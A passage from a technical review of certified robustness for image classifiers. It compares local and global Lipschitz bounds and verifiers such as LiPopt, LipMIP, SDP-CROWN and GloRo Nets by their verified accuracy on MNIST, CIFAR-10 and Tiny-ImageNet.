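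A local bound can be looser than a good global one. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* gives results for 20 small random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, using a ball of radius 1. In 11 of the 20, the most accurate local bound was higher than the global bound from LipSDP-Neuron. With 15 layers of 10 neurons, for example, it was 35.0, compared with 8.3. LipSDP-Neuron chooses all the multipliers together, while the local method works layer by layer, fixing the early multipliers before it processes the later layers. In other cases the local bound was much lower. With 25 layers of 60 neurons, it was 0.002 and took 36 seconds to compute, while the global bound was 7.9 and took 417 seconds.

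The paper's best-known result comes from an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a gradient penalty. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times as large with local bounds as with the product bound. But the product bound, 236.4, is the loosest global bound in common use, so the improvement comes from both using a better method and restricting the input.

The results at different radii let us separate the two. At radius 1/2, all 20 sampled points received the same bound, 59.96, so restricting the bound to a ball seems to have had almost no effect. This bound is already 3.94 times lower than the product bound. Using smaller balls therefore increased the mean certified radius by only another factor of about 1.56. That factor may be a little low, because the test tried only eight radii instead of using bisection. For 8 of the 20 points, the certified radius was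 exactly one of the radii tried, and a finer search might have found a larger one.

The paper's slope formula for ELU, the activation used in these MNIST networks, also has a problem. ELU returns x for positive inputs and γ(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. The paper gives γ as the lowest slope for negative inputs, but the slope there is γeˣ, which is smaller. A range that excludes real slopes can make a bound too low. For γ = 1, the formula would make the function ELU(x) − x appear flat, although its slope is close to −1 for very negative inputs. If γ has its usual value of 1, the code probably uses a different formula, because the published one would fix every slope at 1 and the bounds would not vary with the radius. The reported bounds do vary. The leaky ReLU results do not depend on this formula.

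### Polynomial optimisation

When perturbations are measured by the largest change to any input, the steepness of a single score is the sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives. Latorre and colleagues write this sum as a polynomial in the activation slopes and a sign variable t between −1 and 1 for each input. Their method, LiPopt, computes the smallest upper bound λ on the polynomial that it can prove. For a local bound, they narrow the range of each slope variable using the first two steps of the recipe.

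The proof consists of writing λ minus the polynomial as a sum of products that cannot be negative. In the two-neuron example, the polynomial is t₁s + t₂(1 − s), and

1 − t₁s − t₂(1 − s) = s(1 − t₁) + (1 − s)(1 − t₂).

Every factor on the right is at least zero, so 1 is an upper bound. Adding the separate limits on the two derivatives would give 2. LiPopt finds such sums by linear programming, and allowing products of higher degree gives tighter bounds but much larger programs. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the general form has about 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3.

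Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by exploiting missing connections. Their results for trained MNIST networks concern global constants. They tested local bounds only on random networks with one or two hidden layers. Averaged over 15 networks, the local bounds were clearly below the global bound from the same method.

LiPopt treats the slopes as independent once it has their ranges, so it may count two neurons as active together when no input activates both. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has slope 1 when x is above 1 or below −1 and slope 0 in between, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If both slope variables can equal 1 at once, the bound is 2. Chen and colleagues rule out this combination by adding constraints that require each slope to match the sign of its neuron's input. They then solve a semidefinite relaxation of the resulting problem, which may still overestimate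 the constant.

On the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the local bound for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel was 12.70, 13% below the global bound of 14.56. A relaxation that needs less computation gave a local bound of 16.07, so here too the tighter method's global bound was lower than the looser method's local bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had trained the network with a penalty on a global semidefinite bound. That training may be why restricting the input lowered the bound so little, but one network and one region are not enough to tell.

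Computing the local bound for a single score took 5.7 hours on a laptop. If each margin took as long, certifying one image against its nine rival classes would take about two days. Chen and colleagues therefore used one set of constants for the whole test set, computed over a region containing every possible image rather than locally around each one. These constants certified 98.8% of the 10,000 MNIST test images against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, and 67.6% against changes of up to 0.1. These figures are not VRA, because an image counts even if the network misclassifies it.

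Another of their experiments shows how much a tighter bound can matter for a fixed network. They trained a network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons to separate two classes of artificial points. For perturbations of up to 0.03, their bound certified 62.5% of random inputs, while LiPopt's certified 4.8%. Both bounds covered the same large region, so the whole difference came from the method rather than locality.

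### Exact computation

Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute the local constant of a ReLU network exactly by mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, represents each uncertain neuron's state as 0 or 1 and links it to the neuron's input with linear constraints, so the solver considers only combinations of states that some input in the ball produces. A second version, LipLP, needs less computation because it allows fractional states, but it returns only an upper bound.

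With k uncertain neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of activation states. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with k. Smaller balls make the problem easier because they leave fewer neurons uncertain. In the comparison by Hashemi and colleagues, LipMIP computed the exact values for the network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the computation it required limited the size of network they could include.

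### What the tests leave out

The table lists the largest network for each of the semidefinite, polynomial and exact methods in the tests described above. These sizes are not firm limits.

| Method | Date | Network | Time for one bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local semidefinite program (Hashemi and colleagues) | 2020 | 784 inputs; hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 | Not reported |
| LiPopt | 2020 | 80 inputs; one hidden layer of 80 | Not reported for individual networks |
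| Linked slopes (Chen and colleagues) | 2020 | 784 inputs; one hidden layer of 500 | 5.7 hours |
| LipMIP | 2020 | 2 inputs; two hidden layers of 100 | Not reported |
| *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* | 2025 | 5 inputs; 70 layers of 120 | 3.4 seconds to 24 minutes |

None of these is a convolutional network for colour photographs, the kind for which the tightness ratio left the most room for a local bound to improve on the global one. Many have random weights, and of the trained networks, only the one that Chen and colleagues used was trained to make a global bound tight. A large improvement over a loose global bound on the other networks does not show that a GloRo Net, whose product bound is already fairly tight, would gain as much.

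The studies also mostly report constants or certified radii, which do not translate directly into VRA. If ε is 0.141, doubling an image's certified radius from 0.03 to 0.06 or from 0.2 to 0.4 does not change VRA. A larger radius raises VRA only if the increase takes it past ε, and a mean over all images does not show how many images cross that threshold.

For the MNIST classifier in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, the mean certified radius with local bounds was 0.0122, and the largest among the 20 points was 0.021. The paper describes the points as sampled from the "valid input region", so some may not be actual digits, and their mean lead was only 0.67. Even so, these radii are far smaller than 1.58, the radius at which the MNIST GloRo Net had a VRA of 62.8% using only its global bound.

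## Experiments that add a local bound at runtime or in training

Leino and colleagues estimated how much a tighter bound could add to the VRA of a trained network. If their CIFAR-10 GloRo Net used its global lower bound of 11.0 instead of its upper bound of 15.8, its VRA would rise from 58% to 64%. The lead required for certification would fall from 2.23 to 1.55, which would add the correctly classified images with leads between those values.

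The 64% is not a VRA, because 11.0 is only a lower bound and some of the extra certificates could be false. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes the same objection to using local estimates to certify ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, although these estimates are far below the network's product bound.

The estimate is more useful as a limit on what better global methods could achieve. No sound global bound can be below 11.0, so no global method that uses one bound for every pair of classes could raise this network's VRA above 64%. Its PGD accuracy is 69.2%, and closing the remaining gap of about 5 points would require a local bound or a different kind of proof. Leino and colleagues did not make the same estimate with the local slopes, which averaged 3.7.

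The table shows how much room the MinMax GloRo Nets leave for any better certifier.

| Dataset and radius | VRA | PGD accuracy | Room in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 62.8% | 81.9% | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 58.4% | 69.2% | 10.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 22.4% | 32.3% | 9.9 |

### Deleting neurons that stay constant

Huang and colleagues compute their local bound by deleting the weight-matrix rows and columns for every ReLU whose output stays at zero throughout the ε-ball, then multiplying the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

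Deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's spectral norm, so this bound is never above the product bound. The gap between the two depends on which neurons are deleted. A matrix keeps the same norm if the direction it stretches most does not involve the deleted neurons.

An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore cap each ReLU at a threshold θ learned during training. The method can then also delete neurons whose input stays above θ, because their output is constant.

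Their toy network shows the effect. It has three inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and all thresholds are 1. Each hidden layer multiplies its three inputs by 3, 2 and 1, and the output sums the results. The layers' norms are 3, 3 and √3, so the product bound is 9√3, about 15.6.

Take the input (1, −1, 0) and let each value change by up to 0.1. The steps are:

1. After the first multiplication, the three values lie between 2.7 and 3.3, between −2.2 and −1.8, and between −0.1 and 0.1.
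2. The first neuron is always above the threshold, so its output is fixed at 1. The second is always negative, so its output is fixed at 0. Only the third can vary, between 0 and 0.1.
3. In the second layer, the first value is 3, which the threshold again cuts to 1, and the second is 0. The third still varies between 0 and 0.1.
4. Only the third neuron remains in each layer. Its weights are all 1, so the local bound is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

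This bound is exact because the output rises at slope 1 when the third input is positive. The true global constant is √(9² + 4² + 1²), or about 9.9, because inputs just above zero put all three neurons on their steepest pieces. Most of the drop from 15.6 to 1 therefore comes from restricting the input.

Without the thresholds, the neurons would be ordinary ReLUs. The first would stay on in both layers, the method could delete only the second, and the bound would be 3 × 3 × √2, or about 12.7. An always-on neuron has a slope of exactly 1, so it is as predictable as a constant one, but the method does not use this. Huang and colleagues considered merging the matrices on either side of such neurons, but this splits the bound into several terms whose sum can exceed the product bound.

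MinMax poses a greater problem because it only reorders its inputs, so neither output is constant while both inputs vary. On an ordinary MinMax GloRo Net, the method would have essentially nothing to delete, even if the slopes near the test images were gentle. Huang and colleagues had to train MinMax networks with learned limits on both outputs before the bound could help.

### The same bound on a finished network and in training

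Huang and colleagues tested the bound on a network already trained with BCP (box constrained propagation), a method Lee, Lee and Park introduced in 2020. BCP computes two regions that must both contain the values of the last hidden layer for every input in the ε-ball. One is a ball whose radius is ε times the product of the earlier layers' norms, and the other is a box formed by the ranges of the individual neurons. BCP then searches the points in both regions for the worst score difference. Only the box uses local information, because the ball's radius depends on global norms.

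On a CIFAR-10 network trained with BCP, Huang and colleagues' local bound raised VRA from 51.3% to 51.8% without changing the weights. The network's PGD accuracy was 60.8%, so the bound closed 0.5 points of the 9.5-point gap between VRA and PGD accuracy. When they trained a network of the same architecture with the local bound, its VRA reached 54.3%.

The size of the bounds explains the small gain. The table compares five networks with the same architecture. TRADES and adversarial training both train a network on attacked images but do not control any proven bound.

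| Training | Global bound | Mean local bound | Reduction | PGD accuracy | VRA with local bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.52 × 10⁹ | 4.81 × 10⁸ | 68% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 22,700 | 18,500 | 19% | 70.8% | 0% |
| TRADES | 18,200 | 13,200 | 27% | 72.3% | 0% |
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 2.4% | 60.8% | 51.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 7.89 | 6.68 | 15% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

The local bound falls furthest below the global one in the first three networks, but it certifies nothing there because it is still far too large for any realistic margin between the top two class scores. Brau and colleagues make the related argument in their tutorial that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant does not by itself produce useful certificates, because training must also push the class boundaries away from the inputs.

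For networks that can certify at least some inputs, VRA seems to rise roughly in proportion to the reduction in the bound, by about a fifth of a point per percent. A 2.4% reduction gained 0.5 points on the BCP network, and a 15% reduction gained 3.3 points on the network of Huang and colleagues, compared with its own global bound. The what-if estimate for the GloRo Net was a gain of about 6 points from a 30% reduction. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the proportion cannot hold for larger reductions. At this rate, cutting the GloRo Net's bound from 15.8 to 3.7 would add about 15 points, but its VRA can rise by only 10.8.

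The difference between 51.8% and 54.3% shows that training matters, but the local bound may not account for all of it. The second network also had capped ReLUs, and it trained for 800 epochs (passes through the training set), while Leino and colleagues list 200 for BCP. The 54.3% is the best of three training runs, which averaged 54.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The average advantage over BCP's published 51.3% is therefore 2.7 points, well above the variation between runs. The 0.5-point gain on the finished network does not depend on random variation in training, because the weights did not change.

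Huang and colleagues also designed an extra loss that rewards constant neurons. It cannot explain the CIFAR-10 gain, because they set its weight to zero there. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small weight raised VRA from 19.9% to 20.7%, and a weight ten times larger lowered it to 19.8%.

The CIFAR-10 network has more varying neurons than the BCP network, yet its local bound is lower. Huang and colleagues infer that training tightens the bound by holding constant the neurons that contribute most to the norms, while leaving the others free to help with classification. The network's accuracy supports this inference, since it classifies 70.7% of unperturbed images correctly, 5 points more than the BCP network, and its PGD accuracy is 4 points higher.

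### The cascade at runtime

The network with a VRA of 54.3% is the one on which Huang and colleagues needed local bounds for only 13.8% of test images. The table gives the full cascade, including what happened to those images:

| Stage | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Global bound certifies the correct class | 51.0% |
| Network errs, with or without an attack | 35.2% |
| Left for the local bound | 13.8% |
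| Of these, certified by the local bound | 3.3% |
| Neither certified nor broken | 10.5% |

The local bound therefore certifies 330 of the 1,380 images it is applied to, or about a quarter. It remains unknown whether the predictions for the other 1,050 are robust.

The 13.8% applies to a test set with known labels, where misclassified images can be skipped. A deployed classifier has no labels to identify those images. It can still run an attack and skip the images whose predicted class changes. But this network misclassifies 29.3% of images even without an attack, and some of those images will need local bounds too, because the global bound will not certify their predictions and the attack will not change them.

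Each local bound also takes a lot of computation. The six convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network took an average of between 355 and 928 rounds of power iteration each, in addition to the 137 rounds in the layer mentioned earlier. Together, that is more than 4,000 rounds per image. Huang and colleagues report that certifying a whole CIFAR-10 test set took 7 minutes on a somewhat different network. The GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds, though on different hardware.

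Training is also slower with the local bound. On the CIFAR-10 architecture in the table of bounds, Huang and colleagues measured 6.5 seconds per epoch for GloRo, 26.0 for BCP and 69.8 for their local-bound method. Over 800 epochs, that is about 1.4 hours for GloRo and 15.5 hours for the local-bound method. An older method based on linear programming took 1,369 seconds per epoch.

Storing a starting vector for every image and layer is what keeps the local method affordable. Huang and colleagues tried starting power iteration from random vectors instead:

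| Starting vectors | Rounds per training step | Clean accuracy | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| Stored | 2 | 70.7% | 54.3% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Power iteration underestimates the norms if it runs for too few rounds, so the network trains against a bound that is too low. The network appears certifiable during training but loses its certificates at test time, when the converged norms are much larger.

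Few of the tighter local methods have been used in training, perhaps because of these computational demands. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, for instance, leaves using its local bounds in robust training to future work.

### Does a global bound train better networks than a local one?

Leino and colleagues reported that GloRo Nets outperform BCP, even though BCP uses local information in both training and testing. They took this to suggest that GloRo provides a better training objective despite its looser bound. If so, there would be less reason to spend extra computation on local bounds.

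But their main comparison changes the activation as well as the bound, because their GloRo Nets use MinMax and their BCP networks use ReLU. The appendix gives results for ReLU GloRo Nets trained with each of the two GloRo losses. The table shows the results from whichever loss did better, along with those for the best networks that Huang and colleagues trained with their local bound.

| VRA | BCP, ReLU | GloRo, ReLU | Huang, ReLU | GloRo, MinMax | Huang, MinMax |
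|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 84.7% | 94.6% | – | 95.7% | – |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 47.9% | 51.9% | 55.8% | 62.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.1% | 15.6% | 20.7% | 22.4% | 23.4% |

When both methods use ReLU, GloRo leads BCP by 4 points on MNIST at radius 1.58, is about level on CIFAR-10 and trails by 4.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues write that ReLU GloRo Nets match or outperform BCP, but the Tiny-ImageNet result contradicts this. GloRo's large lead on MNIST at radius 0.3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leino and colleagues had to choose BCP's training settings themselves, and BCP finished more than 9 points behind the older linear-programming method there.

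The activation accounts for much of GloRo's lead over BCP. Switching from ReLU to MinMax raised GloRo's VRA by 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, which is more than its lead on either dataset. This partly reflects an advantage of global bounds, which work with any activation whose Lipschitz constant is known. BCP's analysis is specific to ReLU and would need substantial changes to handle other activations. Local methods can also benefit from MinMax if it is adapted for them, as the capped version by Huang and colleagues shows.

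Their networks have the highest VRA in every comparison that can be made from the table, but it is hard to say how much the local bound contributes. They trained ReLU networks with two losses, one based on GloRo's and one on BCP's, and the table shows the better result for each dataset. But their own comparison uses the weaker of the two published ReLU results for the GloRo baseline.

Against that baseline, adding the local bound to the GloRo loss gains 5.7 points on MNIST, 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and nothing on Tiny-ImageNet. Compared with the better GloRo results, the same networks score 3.9 points higher on MNIST, 0.3 higher on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 lower on Tiny-ImageNet. These differences do not isolate the effect of deleting rows and columns, because the local version of the GloRo loss also keeps BCP's box. The Tiny-ImageNet networks also differ in size.

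The comparisons with BCP's own loss are more consistent, with the local bound adding 0.8 points on MNIST, 3.0 and 3.5 on two CIFAR-10 architectures, and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Training with a local bound therefore seems to help, usually by a few points or less, but the choice of activation matters more.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

One can also change a network so that a local verifier has less to overestimate. Linearity grafting, introduced in 2022, uses linear functions, which have only one slope, to replace some of the ReLUs that might switch within the ball. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose which ones to replace based on the width of each neuron's range multiplied by its outgoing weights. They start from an adversarially trained network, learn the slope and intercept of each new linear function, and continue adversarial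 training.

Their tests allow each colour value of each pixel to change by up to 2/255, so the results cannot be compared with the Euclidean ones above. They certify images with αβ-CROWN, a verifier that bounds the scores over the whole ball and splits the problem into cases if its first attempt fails. The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 network, CNN-B.

| Training | Reported local constant | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | VRA |
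|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| IBP, a certified training method | 20.82 | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| MTL-IBP, a newer certified method | – | 71.5% | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Grafting raised VRA by 15.3 points and lowered PGD accuracy by 6.6. The gap between the two shrank from 26.3 points to 4.4, so most predictions that still withstand PGD can be certified. On a network with 17 million parameters, VRA rose from 0.2% to 51.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.9%. On MNIST, the method did worse than the original form of grafting, reaching 81.8% compared with 95.3%.

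MTL-IBP trains directly on proven bounds and does better than grafting at about the same clean accuracy. Grafting trained faster, taking 39 minutes compared with 183 for MTL-IBP.

Han and Kim attribute the gain to a smaller local Lipschitz constant, but their evidence is weak. Their proofs equate the local constant with the width of the output's range over the ball divided by the width of the ball, but the two can differ. Between −ε and ε, for example, ReLU's output range has width ε, so the quotient is 1/2, while its Lipschitz constant is 1. If they computed the reported constants in the same way, the fall from 65.95 to 16.63 measures how tightly the verifier encloses the outputs, and the function may not have become less steep.

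Grafting can even make a function steeper. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but replacing the first ReLU with the linear function x gives x − ReLU(x), which has slope 1 for negative inputs.

The choice of neurons also seems to matter little. When Han and Kim grafted the lowest-scoring neurons instead of the highest-scoring ones, the reported constant rose from 16.63 to 17.49 and VRA fell from 52.0% to 51.7%, a difference of three images out of the 1,000 they verified.

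### A stronger local verifier on networks trained for a global bound

The small gain on the BCP network could mean that local information helps little once training has made the global bound tight, or that deleting rows and columns is too crude a way to use that information. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a better test because they applied a much stronger local verifier to networks they had retrained to have a small product bound.

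SDP-CROWN builds on bound propagation and does not compute a Lipschitz constant. Bound propagation finds a linear function that stays below the margin everywhere in the ball. The lowest value of a linear function over a ball is easy to compute, and if it is positive, the prediction is robust.

Ordinary bound propagation handles each neuron separately, so it replaces the Euclidean ball with the smallest box that contains it. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. The resulting bounds therefore cover many inputs that the attacker cannot reach.

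SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of the linear function but uses semidefinite programming to work out how far the function must shift downwards to stay valid on the ball itself. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

on the ball of radius 1 around the origin. Its lowest value there is −√2, or about −1.41. Bound propagation uses the linear function −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, whose lowest value on the ball is about −1.71. SDP-CROWN shifts the function down by only 0.71 instead of 1, and its lowest value is then −1.41, which is exact. In general, the shift can be up to √n times smaller. The method adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs about n² for a layer of n neurons.

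Chiu and colleagues tested nine ReLU networks on the first 200 test images. Their product bound uses the same margin formula as a GloRo Net. LipSDP is a semidefinite programming method for global Lipschitz constants. The table gives its best result where it could run.

| Network and radius | Product bound | LipSDP | SDP-CROWN | PGD accuracy | Seconds per image, SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
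| MNIST, MLP, 1.0 | 29.0% | 30.5% | 32.5% | 54.0% | 2.5 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 77.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 12 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge, 0.3 | 77.0% | – | 79.5% | 84.0% | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 49.0% | 55.5% | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 33.0% | – | 49.5% | 59.5% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 36.5% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 47.0% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, 24/255 | 33.0% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 52.5% | 9 |
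| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep, 24/255 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 46.0% | 50.5% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 47.5% | – | 63.5% | 72.5% | 73 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, SDP-CROWN raised VRA by 6 to 16.5 points and closed between 54% and 64% of the gap to PGD accuracy. The better global bound from LipSDP added at most 2 points. This fits the lower bounds for the MinMax GloRo Nets, where uneven steepness seemed to account for more of the gap than looseness in the product. The CIFAR-10 gains are large and appear on all six networks, but the smaller gains on MNIST are uncertain as estimates for the full test set, because with only 200 images each point is two images.

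Some of SDP-CROWN's gains may come from using the direction of the slope, not just from gentler slopes near the images. A linear lower bound accounts for direction, so it can certify a prediction when the steep slope leads away from the class boundary. Even an exact local Lipschitz constant would miss some of those predictions. The gains therefore show what local verification can add at runtime, which may be more than a local Lipschitz bound could add.

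These networks also left more room for a local bound to help than the best GloRo Nets do. On ConvLarge, the product bound certified 47.5% of images at a radius of 8/255, and SDP-CROWN raised this to 63.5%. The MinMax GloRo Net certified 58.4% at 36/255 with its global bound alone. Any image certified at that radius is also certified at smaller ones, so the GloRo Net's VRA is at least 58.4% at 8/255 and at 24/255, where SDP-CROWN's best result was 49.5%. The architectures and test samples differ, but training a network well for a global bound can evidently help as much as a strong local verifier.

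Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN only on ReLU networks, not on a MinMax GloRo Net. It should in principle work on one, since max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b) and the minimum has a similar form, but how tight the resulting bound would be is an open question.

### Slower verifiers as a fallback

If SDP-CROWN were used as the fallback that Leino and colleagues proposed, the product bound would certify 47.5% of images for ConvLarge and PGD would rule out another 27.5%, leaving a quarter for SDP-CROWN. In a test set of 10,000, that quarter is 2,500 images, which at 73 seconds each would take about 51 hours on one graphics processor, compared with just over 200 hours for the full set. This is practical for evaluating a network but too slow for certifying predictions as they are made.

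Given unlimited time, a complete verifier decides every case. Huang and colleagues ran one, αβ-CROWN, on a CIFAR-10 network trained so that few of its ReLUs switch. It verified 51.1% of images at radius 36/255, 1.3 points below the network's PGD accuracy of 52.4%, but took about 150 GPU hours. Their own local bound left a gap of 10.7 points between PGD accuracy and VRA on a network with the same architecture. That network still had the higher VRA, 53.5%, because training had reduced its accuracy less. When they ran αβ-CROWN on an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, it verified none of the images.

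Complete verifiers can also do worse than the product bound under a time limit. On ConvLarge, Chiu and colleagues found that three verifiers that split ReLUs into cases certified only 5% to 6% of images and took nearly five minutes per image. The networks' small product bounds did not help these verifiers, which still enclosed the Euclidean ball in a box for most of their calculations.

The result was the opposite on the small MNIST network, where the best of the three certified 41%, compared with 29% for the product bound and 32.5% for SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite verifier reached 53%, one point below PGD accuracy, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other eight networks. Since all these methods are sound, a user could run several on the same image and accept a certificate from any of them. Chiu and colleagues report each method separately, so their results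 do not show how many more images combining them would certify.

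## Results from networks trained on a global bound alone

Classifiers that use only a global bound, in training and at test time, have raised VRA on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 58.4% in 2021 to 81.7% in 2026. The table shows part of that rise and excludes networks trained on extra, computer-generated images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet and compiled most of the earlier figures. LipNeXt comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Cayley, LOT and SOC are ways of building layers that never increase distances.

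| Year | Network | Bound | Parameters | Clean accuracy | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GloRo Net, MinMax | Global | – | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| 2021 | Huang and colleagues, MinMax | Local | – | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| 2021 | Cayley | Global | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| 2022 | LOT | Global | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| 2022 | SOC with a margin penalty | Global | 40 million | 79.1% | 66.5% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | Global | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% |
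| 2025 | BRONet | Global | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | Global | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |

By the end of 2021, a network trained on a global bound alone had already exceeded the best certified accuracy achieved with local bounds, though its clean accuracy was lower. LiResNet's certified accuracy then exceeded 69.2%, the PGD accuracy of the 2021 GloRo Net. Even a perfect certifier could not have certified the 2021 network above that figure, so changing the network and its training raised certified accuracy more than any tighter bound applied to the 2021 network at runtime could have.

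### Layers with constant at most 1

A GloRo Net lets the norms of its layers vary and penalises the resulting bound. Most later networks instead keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, usually by making the weight matrix W orthogonal. WᵀW is then the identity matrix, and W preserves the length of every vector.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train weight matrices to be orthogonal. The first adds a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I, which pushes the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula that turns any matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one, and trains the free parameters with ordinary gradient descent. The third starts from orthogonal weights and takes only optimisation steps that keep them orthogonal.

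BRONet uses the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁), which has the same length. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues take a Fourier transform and apply the formula separately at each frequency.

All singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so an orthogonal layer doesn't stretch some directions more than others. This removes one of the main causes of looseness that Kuang and colleagues isolated. Activations such as MinMax and absolute value avoid another, because they have no flat pieces. Both properties tighten the bound considerably in deep networks. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023), Losch, Stutz and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks, each with 85 layers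 whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1. The steepest slopes they found were 78% and 88% of the product bounds, so the bounds were at most 1.28 and 1.14 times the true Lipschitz constants.

A tight product bound does not make the whole network equally steep everywhere. It would if every layer had as many outputs as inputs, every weight matrix were orthogonal and every activation preserved the length of small changes. Each margin's gradient would then have the same length at almost every input, and local bounds could add nothing. But image classifiers usually expand the image into many more features, and slopes can cancel after such a step. Consider

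f(x) = ½|x| + ½|x − 1|.

A network can compute f with two layers. The first maps x to x/√2 and (x − 1)/√2 and takes absolute values, and the second adds the results with weights of 1/√2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, and the product bound of 1 is exact because f has slope 1 when x is above 1. Between 0 and 1, the slopes of the two terms cancel and f is flat, so the local constant near 0.5 is 0 even though neither layer's norm bound is loose.

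### A larger constant with a tighter bound

A small Lipschitz constant differs from a tight bound, and the calibrated loss of Losch and colleagues helps to distinguish the two. They argue that losses such as GloRo's make the constant too small. These losses convert scores into probabilities using a curve of fixed width. As training shrinks the constant, it also shrinks the scores, so many images never reach the flat part of the curve, where the loss is low. The decision boundary may also become too smooth to follow the data.

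For two classes, the calibrated loss first divides the score f(x) by the current bound K. The result is the certified distance from x to the boundary, with a sign for the side. The loss then converts this distance into a probability, using a logistic curve of width

σ = ε / ln((1 − p)/p).

The user chooses p, which Losch and colleagues call the slack. It is the probability that the curve gives to the correct class when the input is ε inside the wrong class's region. A larger p means a smaller penalty. The loss then shifts the curve by ε, so an image needs a certified radius of ε to reach a probability of one half.

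Because the loss divides the scores by K, multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the probabilities. The slack limits 1/σ, the effective constant of the rescaled scores that enter the logistic curve. For ε = 0.15, this constant is 46 when p = 0.001 and 15 when p = 0.1.

Losch and colleagues measured tightness with the same kind of global search that Leino and colleagues used, starting from 4,000 pairs of training images and taking 1,000 steps. They then divided the largest slope they found by the product bound. This gives the global lower bound as a share of the global upper bound, which is different from the tightness ratio.

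| Network | Loss | Effective constant | Global lower ÷ global upper | VRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | GloRo | 15.8 | 70% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | Calibrated | 11.6 | 78% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | GloRo | 7.4 | 71% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | Calibrated | 11.6 | 80% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SOC with 20 layers | Original | 5.6 | 86% | 62.6% |
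| CIFAR-10, SOC with 20 layers | Calibrated | 14.7 | 86% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8 convolutional layers | GloRo | 3.9 | 53% | 23.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8 convolutional layers | Calibrated | 10.6 | 64% | 25.9% |

Before any rescaling, the first calibrated network has a product bound of 709.3, about 45 times that of the GloRo Net. It therefore needs a lead of about 100 to certify an image at 36/255, compared with 2.23 for the GloRo Net, yet it certifies more images. Dividing all its scores by 45 would reduce the bound to 15.8 without changing any certificates.

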